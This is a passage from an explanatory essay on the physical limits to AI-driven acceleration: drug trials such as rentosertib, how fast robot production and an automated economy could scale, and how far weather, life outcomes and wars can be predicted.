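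AI could make this problem worse. A system that searches millions of molecules for the one that moves a surrogate the most may find one that does so without helping patients. AI could also help, by comparing many surrogates across old trials to find which ones predicted the real outcome. The outcomes of those trials are already known, so this could be quick where the data exist. Getting access to the data may be harder. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a measure for osteoporosis trials, held up by data scattered across companies, weak funding and slow official procedures.

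### An AI-designed drug reaches its final trial

Drugs usually go through three phases of testing in people. Phase I is mainly a safety test in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III is a larger trial meant to confirm that it does. Rentosertib is the first drug developed with generative AI to reach Phase III, according to its developer, Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis.

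At the end of 2019, the company's AI picked out the protein that the drug blocks. The AI also designed the molecule. AJMC reports that finding the drug candidate took 18 months, and that the first tests in people finished 30 months after the search began. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that its projects usually reach a candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods.

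A Phase II trial then compared three doses with a placebo in 71 patients over 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico Medicine would skip a second, larger Phase II trial in China and go straight to Phase III. The company announced on September 9, 2026 that the first patient in the Phase III trial had received a dose.

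The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico hopes to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the early work, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

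If everything goes to plan, the drug rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years to develop. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years as the usual range. Finding the candidate took 18 months, so finding it instantly would have made the whole process only about 1.16 times as fast.

Faster recruitment may save more time. The company has allowed 26 months to find 320 patients at about 50 hospitals, so each hospital enrols roughly one patient every four months. Filling the trial in six months would save 20 months, more than the company could have saved by finding the drug instantly. AI might help by searching medical records for suitable patients, though hospitals would have to share the records and patients would have to agree to take part.

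### How often AI-designed drugs succeed

Faster drug discovery matters less if most drugs fail in trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of drugs discovered with AI. Of the 24 with Phase I results, 21 succeeded, or about 88 percent. Four of the ten with Phase II results succeeded. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical success rates of 40 to 65 percent for Phase I and about 40 percent for Phase II.

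A newer comparison found a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs from small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled drugs had finished Phase III to judge how well they do there.

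One explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules but not at understanding disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, while Phase II tests whether acting on its target helps patients. The Phase I results may also be good because many AI projects work on targets that other drugs have already shown to be fairly safe. Four successes among ten drugs in Phase II are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so AI could be raising that rate without the data showing it yet.

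A higher Phase I pass rate would bring more drugs to patients even if nothing else improved. Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass Phase I, 40 percent of those pass Phase II and 58 percent of those pass Phase III. About 12 percent then pass all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 75 percent raises the total to about 17 percent. Each drug would still take just as long to develop. Roland reports that development times across the industry got longer in 2025, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients and companies left longer gaps between trials.

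### How far a trial can shrink

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly testing can go when nearly everything favours speed. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use 11 months later, in December. Because the design took only a few days, a smarter designer could hardly have brought the authorisation forward.

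The final trials were quick for the reasons in the table. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people during a severe epidemic, so cases came in fast. The vaccine also worked extremely well, with 162 of the first 170 cases that counted in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. By the formula, a handful of cases would be enough to detect an effect that large. Companies also overlapped stages that are normally sequential, and they and governments paid for production before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked.

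Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months and should arguably have taken about two. That would have required different rules as well as faster work. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and American regulators wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after the second. Those two waits add up to nearly three months, before counting earlier safety tests or the time to enrol people. How much follow-up to require is a choice about how much risk society will take, and there was a serious case for requiring less in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day.

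A short trial leaves some questions open whatever the rules are. Nobody could know in December 2020 how well the Covid-19 vaccines would protect people a year later. Rare side effects were also hard to detect. A reaction that occurred in none of about 21,700 vaccinated people could still affect up to one person in 7,000. Doctors recognised the small risk of heart inflammation in young men only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

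Drugs against ageing are nearly the opposite case, because their outcome may take decades to appear and the benefit in any one year could be small. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a measurement of ageing that stays reliable when people design drugs to improve it. Researchers could start looking for one in decades-old blood samples from volunteers, since they already know which volunteers stayed healthy and which died. But none of those volunteers took the new drugs, so the samples can't show whether a drug that improves the measurement also lengthens life.

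## How fast factories and robots can multiply

After a new material or machine has passed its tests, somebody still has to make it in quantity. Software hardly has this problem, because a company that has trained an AI model can copy the file to every suitable computer it owns within hours. To build a million robots from a perfected design, a company needs motors, gears and sensors for each one, a factory to assemble them in, and machine tools to make the parts. Those tools come from other factories, which may have shortages of their own.

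### Robot production today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing. The doubling time is how long output takes to become twice as large.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
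| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average of the five doubling times is about three years. Growing from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million, slightly more than the number of cars and trucks the world makes now, would take about 12.6 doublings. That is 38 years at three years per doubling, 12.6 years at one year, and a little over six years at six months.

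The three-year average is a poor guide to humanoids, because it also includes vacuum cleaners and factory arms. But the six-month figure may not last. Fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

So far the growth has continued. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other estimates, from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a still higher figure. But the highest count is only about one doubling above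 the lowest, so the uncertainty matters much less than the doubling time.

Demand for humanoid robots will probably stall unless they become more useful. Tesla now builds several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week. But *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that their hands break, suppliers can't keep up, and the AI doesn't carry over what it has learned to new tasks.

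### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière examine what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were not a constraint. Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

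Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is manageable for a world that already makes tens of millions of cars a year. Companies can build many factories at once, so construction delays the first large wave of robots more than it limits how many are eventually made.

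Parts could be a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The basic humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 robots. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but only about ten times the rate IDC counted in early 2026. Other industries need reducers too, so the real limit is lower.

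Making more reducers would not solve the problem for long, because supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. More dexterous robots also need more gears. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and if other companies copy it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Tesla aims to be able to build a million robots a year at its factory in Fremont, California, and Elon Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Even a million basic humanoids would need twice the world's present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

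Manufacturers can expand, however. Reducers don't need the ultra-clean rooms that computer chips do, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. These estimates assume that people run the expansion with little help from the robots.

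### The fastest build-ups in history

Past emergencies show how quickly factories can increase production when a government or army badly wants something. The growth factors below come from Denain and Rivière. A factor of 2 means output doubles every year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
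| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Manufacturers can therefore double the output of a complicated product every year, and they have done it without AI. But they did it partly by diverting resources from the rest of the economy. American car factories could make tanks because they stopped making cars. Even at the height of the war, the American economy as a whole grew by less than 20 percent a year, a rate at which doubling would take about four years.

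The humanoid industry is still so small that its makers could borrow capacity from other industries for a long time. Ten million humanoids a year would be about a tenth of the number of vehicles the world makes. The wartime examples are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast the first few million robots could arrive, but a poor guide to how fast mines, power stations and factories could all double together, because then there is no other industry to borrow from.

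### Robots that build robots

Growth could become much faster if robots did all the work of making more robots, because the number of human workers would no longer limit production. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, calls this an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages.

At first, people still do the physical work while AI directs them. It might watch through phone cameras, advise each worker and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that making the average worker as good as the best could double output, running every firm as well as the top firms could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

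That estimate is probably too high. The best firms may do well partly because they have the best workers, so multiplying the factors counts some of the benefit twice. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between factories to things AI could provide, such as better management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. Faster workers also need more materials. A bricklayer who works twice as fast uses twice as many bricks, so ten times the output would need far more mines, kilns and power stations, which people would have to build first.

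Autonomous factories come next, with robots replacing the human workers. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, but Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in about one year at this stage, even with today's physical technology. They reach that figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so it could reproduce its own capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
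- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year could pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI planning shortens it again to about one.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and it doesn't have to produce steel, computer chips or power lines.

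### Learning by making

Machines usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can build them twice as fast, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, so they estimate from other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

If costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week. But there would also be 262,000 times as many robots, so a starting population of one million would have grown to about 260 billion, or more than 30 for every person on Earth. If costs halve only every five doublings,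 reaching the same speed takes 30 doublings, which is a billionfold increase in the number of robots.

If improvement comes only from experience, weekly doublings require enormous production first, and energy or materials could run short before then. Davidson and Hadshar's rough calculation, however, suggests that doubling times could fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that a superintelligence might learn more from each robot than people do, and so need to make fewer, but nobody can measure that yet. Simulation could replace some of the experience, but a worn bearing or a weak weld may show up only after months of use.

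### An estimate from government statistics

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The data come from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

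A single imaginary industry shows the basic calculation. Suppose its factories and machines are worth $65 million and it makes $100 million of goods a year. Producing these uses up $50 million of materials, and replacing worn-out machines takes $10 million. The remaining $40 million can become new factories and machines, so

growth rate = (100 − 50 − 10) / 65 = 0.62 per year

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.1 years. Binder does this calculation for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. That mix contains far more machinery and metal and far fewer consumer goods than today's economy.

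*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, which gives the full calculation, starts with free labour and then adds one complication at a time:

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, present working hours | Doubling time, working around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
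| Also time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even a three-year doubling time would be very fast for a whole economy. But these rates assume that the economy already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the transition to that mix. If construction takes effect after half a year and half of all output is invested, energy production takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

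In a later estimate, Binder allows production methods to change, for example by removing offices and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. The estimate assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay and builds everything as fast as anyone has yet managed. It also leaves out the current years-long waiting lists for equipment such as turbines and transformers.

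Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If factories could grow at a rate g₀ without any delay, but new capital takes τ years to become useful, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−gτ)

With a g₀ of 1 and a delay of half a year, the doubling time is about a year. If the factories were ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to 25 days without the delay, but only to just over three months with it. A faster economy therefore gains less from better machines and more from faster construction.

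### Regulation, raw materials and heat

According to Forethought, which interviewed Binder, his estimate of roughly yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The calculations in Part 1 partly support this. If materials sat in unfinished buildings for an average of two years, as they would in projects lasting about four years, the economy could still double in about 17 months, before counting costlier mining or consumption. Binder accepts that permits and public opposition would slow growth, but he thinks competition would lead some countries to go ahead.

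He also thinks there are enough raw materials, except for oil, for an economy many times larger than today's. In his model, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining 20 times as capital-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

Even an affordable mine can open too late. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use, and they now mine about 23 million tonnes a year. Doubling the amount in use would take 35 times the present output if done within a year, or nearly nine times if done within four. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, but much of that time is spent on exploration and permits, and companies could start with deposits they already know about. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment, and the new economy would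 not need to duplicate the copper pipes and wires in people's homes. A participant in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that raw materials have never held back growth before, so sceptics should explain why they would now. One possible explanation is that growth used to be slow enough for mines to open in time.

Energy is a tighter limit. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years with today's solar technology to produce enough energy to replace its own equipment, far longer than any other major industry. Better chemistry can't help much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows. Binder proposes using much less material. His solar panels would be thin plastic films with perovskite cells. They would be built to last one year, so the cells' short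 life would matter less than it does on a roof. He calculates that such an energy system could double in ten days to a month. However, a catalyst in its batteries has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Robots and chips may also take longer to multiply than solar panels.

Heat would eventually become a problem too, since nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts. At 1,000 terawatts, the heat would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than six years. Solar power would delay the problem, because the ground would have turned most of that sunlight into heat anyway.

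### Hidden shortages and unwritten skills

Input-output tables can miss shortages of particular parts. Binder's model of the transition has only 71 sectors and groups gear makers into one large machinery sector, so a shortage of reducers would not appear in it. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that his model might miss such a bottleneck. Such a shortage would probably delay the early doublings most, since high prices would encourage companies to expand supply or redesign the product.

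Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The likelihood depends heavily on whether AI can do all the work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move into the remaining jobs.

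That works only if people can learn those jobs quickly. A former accountant can't repair a chip-making machine without long training, and experienced technicians often know things that nobody has written down, such as how a cutting tool sounds just before it breaks. Robots may also have to learn these skills by practicing and making mistakes on real machines. But once one robot has learned to hear that a tool is about to break, its owner can copy the skill to every similar robot within hours, so a second factory doesn't have to repeat the training as it would with apprentices.

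## Limits on predicting physical and social systems

People could better prepare for next month's weather or next year's wars if they could predict them, and they would need fewer experiments if they could calculate exactly how a material behaves. Greater intelligence helps with all three kinds of prediction, but how much it helps depends on why the prediction is hard.

### How long a forecast lasts

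Errors in a chaotic system keep doubling, and a simple formula shows how long a forecast stays useful. If the first measurement is off by e₀, the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to e_max, and errors double every d days, the forecast lasts

T = d × log₂(e_max / e₀)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. Another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits are real but points out that people aren't necessarily near them.

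By this formula, better measurements always let us predict somewhat further ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suspected that this is not true of the atmosphere. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), he argued that errors grow faster in small features than in large ones, and then spread to the larger ones. An error in the position of a cloud can double within hours, while an error in a large weather system takes days to double.

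Suppose an error needs five days to spread from features half the size of a large storm to the storm itself. In a standard theory of turbulence, an error starting in features half as big takes about 63 percent as long to spread to features twice their size. The total time to reach the storm is then 5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … days, which never exceeds about 13.5 days, however small the features where the error starts. Measuring everything down to a thousandth of the storm's size would allow a forecast of 13.4 days, and measuring all the smaller features perfectly would add about three hours.

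*The real butterfly effect* (2014) argues that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" to mean this fixed barrier rather than ordinary sensitivity to small changes. Whether the barrier exists depends on how much energy the small motions have. If they had much less, every step would take about equally long, and the total time would have no upper limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's theory but have objected to the simplified equations behind it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at large scales. Measuring large features better might therefore improve forecasts more than measuring tiny ones.

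The familiar two-week estimate for the limit of weather prediction is older than Lorenz's paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates from more detailed models are about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

### What AI weather models have extended

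AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather. They outperform the best physics-based models at forecasting up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

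Experts once thought forecasting the weather from past data was out of reach. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn patterns that apply to days outside their training data, so the limit on searching for matching days isn't necessarily a limit on forecasting from past data.

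Forecasts beyond two weeks have improved less. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, trained a program to correct recurring errors in other models' forecasts for three to four weeks ahead. Their entry won every category of an international competition in autumn 2025, against 34 other teams. It also doubled the average score of a leading AI model, but that score was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming typical weather for the season and 1 is perfect. These forecasts also give the chances of a warm or wet week, not the weather on a particular day.

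Judah Cohen, who helped develop the method, never fully believed in the two-week limit. He told Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, that the atmosphere tends to fall into the same few patterns, so one event can help predict the next. Some slow patterns remain predictable for longer than two weeks. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from the European weather centre ECMWF, reports that the centre's new AI model can predict part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of tropical storms that travels eastwards, about eight days further ahead than its physics-based model. Overall, the two models are about equally good from week two to week six.

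The most direct challenge to the limit comes from an experiment on past weather. Vonich and Hakim took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until Google DeepMind's GraphCast model reproduced the weather that followed. This cut the errors in ten-day forecasts by an average of 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. A real forecaster couldn't make these adjustments, because they require knowing the later weather. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if such starting states exist, the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month.

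The adjustments to the starting state may instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 percent. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had, so researchers can't tell from a good fit whether the measurements or the model had been wrong.

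AI weather models also seem to lack the butterfly effect. Chen and colleagues tested four that produce many possible forecasts, and found that they failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. This could mean that small errors matter less than Lorenz thought, as Vonich and Hakim suggest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute the result to training data that leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. The models still learn the average effect of those motions on larger weather patterns.

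To test this, they ran four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps had something resembling a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. They also trained AI models to predict past weather from present weather, and one succeeded for 6.5 days. Physics-based equations break down quickly when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase information. The missing butterfly effect is therefore probably a product of the training data, which makes it weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks one.

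### Calculations too large for any computer

Even with perfect measurements, some calculations would remain out of reach. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of several particles requires a number for every possible combination of their states. If each particle has two possible states, like the spin of an electron, n particles require 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles require about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill roughly 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Chemists therefore use approximations such as DFT. A quantum computer could represent 300 such particles directly, but computer scientists don't expect it to solve every problem about them quickly.

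Many planning problems have a similar difficulty. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge class of puzzles whose answers are easy to check. Nearly all believe that no such method exists. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, concludes that these problems constrain any intelligence, however great. It proposes using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers already use them to keep messages secret.

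Even good approximations can be NP-hard to guarantee. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up apart. Tossing a coin for each child separates half of the pairs on average. A method published in 1995 guarantees an average of at least 87.8 percent of the number separated by the best possible split. In his Unique Games Conjecture of 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from cases where hardly any can. Other researchers showed that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more than 87.8 percent for every class is NP-hard.

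OpenAI's AI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. The result means that if no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, neither people nor any future AI system can find a fast method that always beats the 1995 guarantee.

But the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that "always" is a demanding standard. These theorems cover every possible case, including contrived ones that nobody will meet. A computer could never find the shortest round trip through sixty cities by checking every route, because there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ of them. Yet mathematicians have found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none is shorter. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

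People can also change the problem. Warehouse owners can put markings on the floor to help robots find their way, so the robots don't need human eyesight. Gwern adds that AI doesn't have to solve NP-hard problems perfectly to surpass people, who can't do so either.

This reply is convincing for delivery routes and factory schedules, where a plan one percent worse than the best costs about one percent more. It is weaker where a small error changes the answer. An error of 0.02 electronvolts per atom can decide whether a predicted crystal counts as stable, and in a chaotic system an approximation error grows like any other. Encryption is another exception, because its designers look for problems that are hard in ordinary cases as well as contrived ones. Gwern points out that even there, spies often steal the key instead of breaking the code.

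### Predicting individual lives

Weather forecasters improve because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether it was right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters among the professions whose experts perform well. The review listed parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, who mostly predict what people will do, among the professions whose experts perform badly.

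The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge to test whether better software and more data would fix this. They reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The researchers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received some of the age 15 results and had to predict the rest.

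Predicting the average for everybody scored 0, and perfect predictions scored 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than when predicting the average. A simple model with four variables chosen by a researcher did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used many different methods but tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

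Greater intelligence could help with one cause of these errors. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so they may have missed real patterns. Data on more families would also reduce this kind of error. But other causes were absent from the data, and only new information could reduce the errors they produced. For example, a parent might die when the child is 12, or a teacher might take an interest in a struggling pupil. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and described both kinds of error in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024).

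A Danish project used data on far more people. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on official records of the health, jobs and incomes of millions of people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years considerably better than earlier methods. This is progress, but death has medical causes that such records partly capture, and the result can't be compared directly with a prediction of a teenager's grades.

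Groups can be much easier to predict than individuals. If each of 10,000 families has a 5 percent chance of eviction, and these chances are independent, the number evicted will usually be between about 455 and 545, even if nobody can predict which families they will be. This stops working when people influence one another. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were divided into eight separate groups and could see what others in their own group had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest was hard to predict.

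### Predicting wars

A simple rule can match conflict forecasts that look impressive. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead. Its forecasts for 2020 to 2022 predicted almost constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Assuming that fighting would continue where it was already happening would have produced the same prediction. When VIEWS asked outside teams to predict changes in violence instead, combining their models gave better forecasts than the average team's. But a forecast of no change is hard to beat, because the level of violence changes little in most months.

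New outbreaks of violence are harder to predict than continuing violence, even with unusually good data. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), by Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, used two decades of local records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors. Its models reliably identified the places where violence persisted, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

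News reports can give some warning of war. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used more than four million newspaper articles to estimate the risk of conflict in countries that had been peaceful. But outbreaks are so rare that even a good system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one peaceful country in 100 goes to war each year, and a system catches 80 percent of these outbreaks but wrongly raises the alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. Out of 10,000 yearly forecasts, it gives 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its warnings come before a war. That is still about seven times the usual risk, which may justify mediation but not military intervention.

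Language models can read far more news than any analyst, and they have improved quickly at forecasting in general. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Based on the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.

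The test provides weaker evidence about predicting the outbreak of wars, because it covers many subjects and its conflict questions often concern whether violence in a country will exceed its recent average. Testing models on past wars doesn't provide strong evidence either, since their training data may include accounts of how those wars began. Researchers have to wait for new wars, and few begin each year.

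The missing information may also be secret, because leaders hide their plans and their strength. From late 2021 American officials warned that Russia might launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. They had seen troops gathering and had intelligence about Russian plans. Several European governments saw the same troops but doubted that Russia would attack, partly because they thought an invasion would be a mistake. An AI with only public data would have faced much the same uncertainty, since better reasoning can't fully replace a good source of secret information.

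### Forecasts that people react to

People often change their behaviour in response to a prediction, whereas a forecast doesn't alter a storm's path. If an app predicts a traffic jam, some drivers take another road and the jam may never form. A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money and makes it fail.

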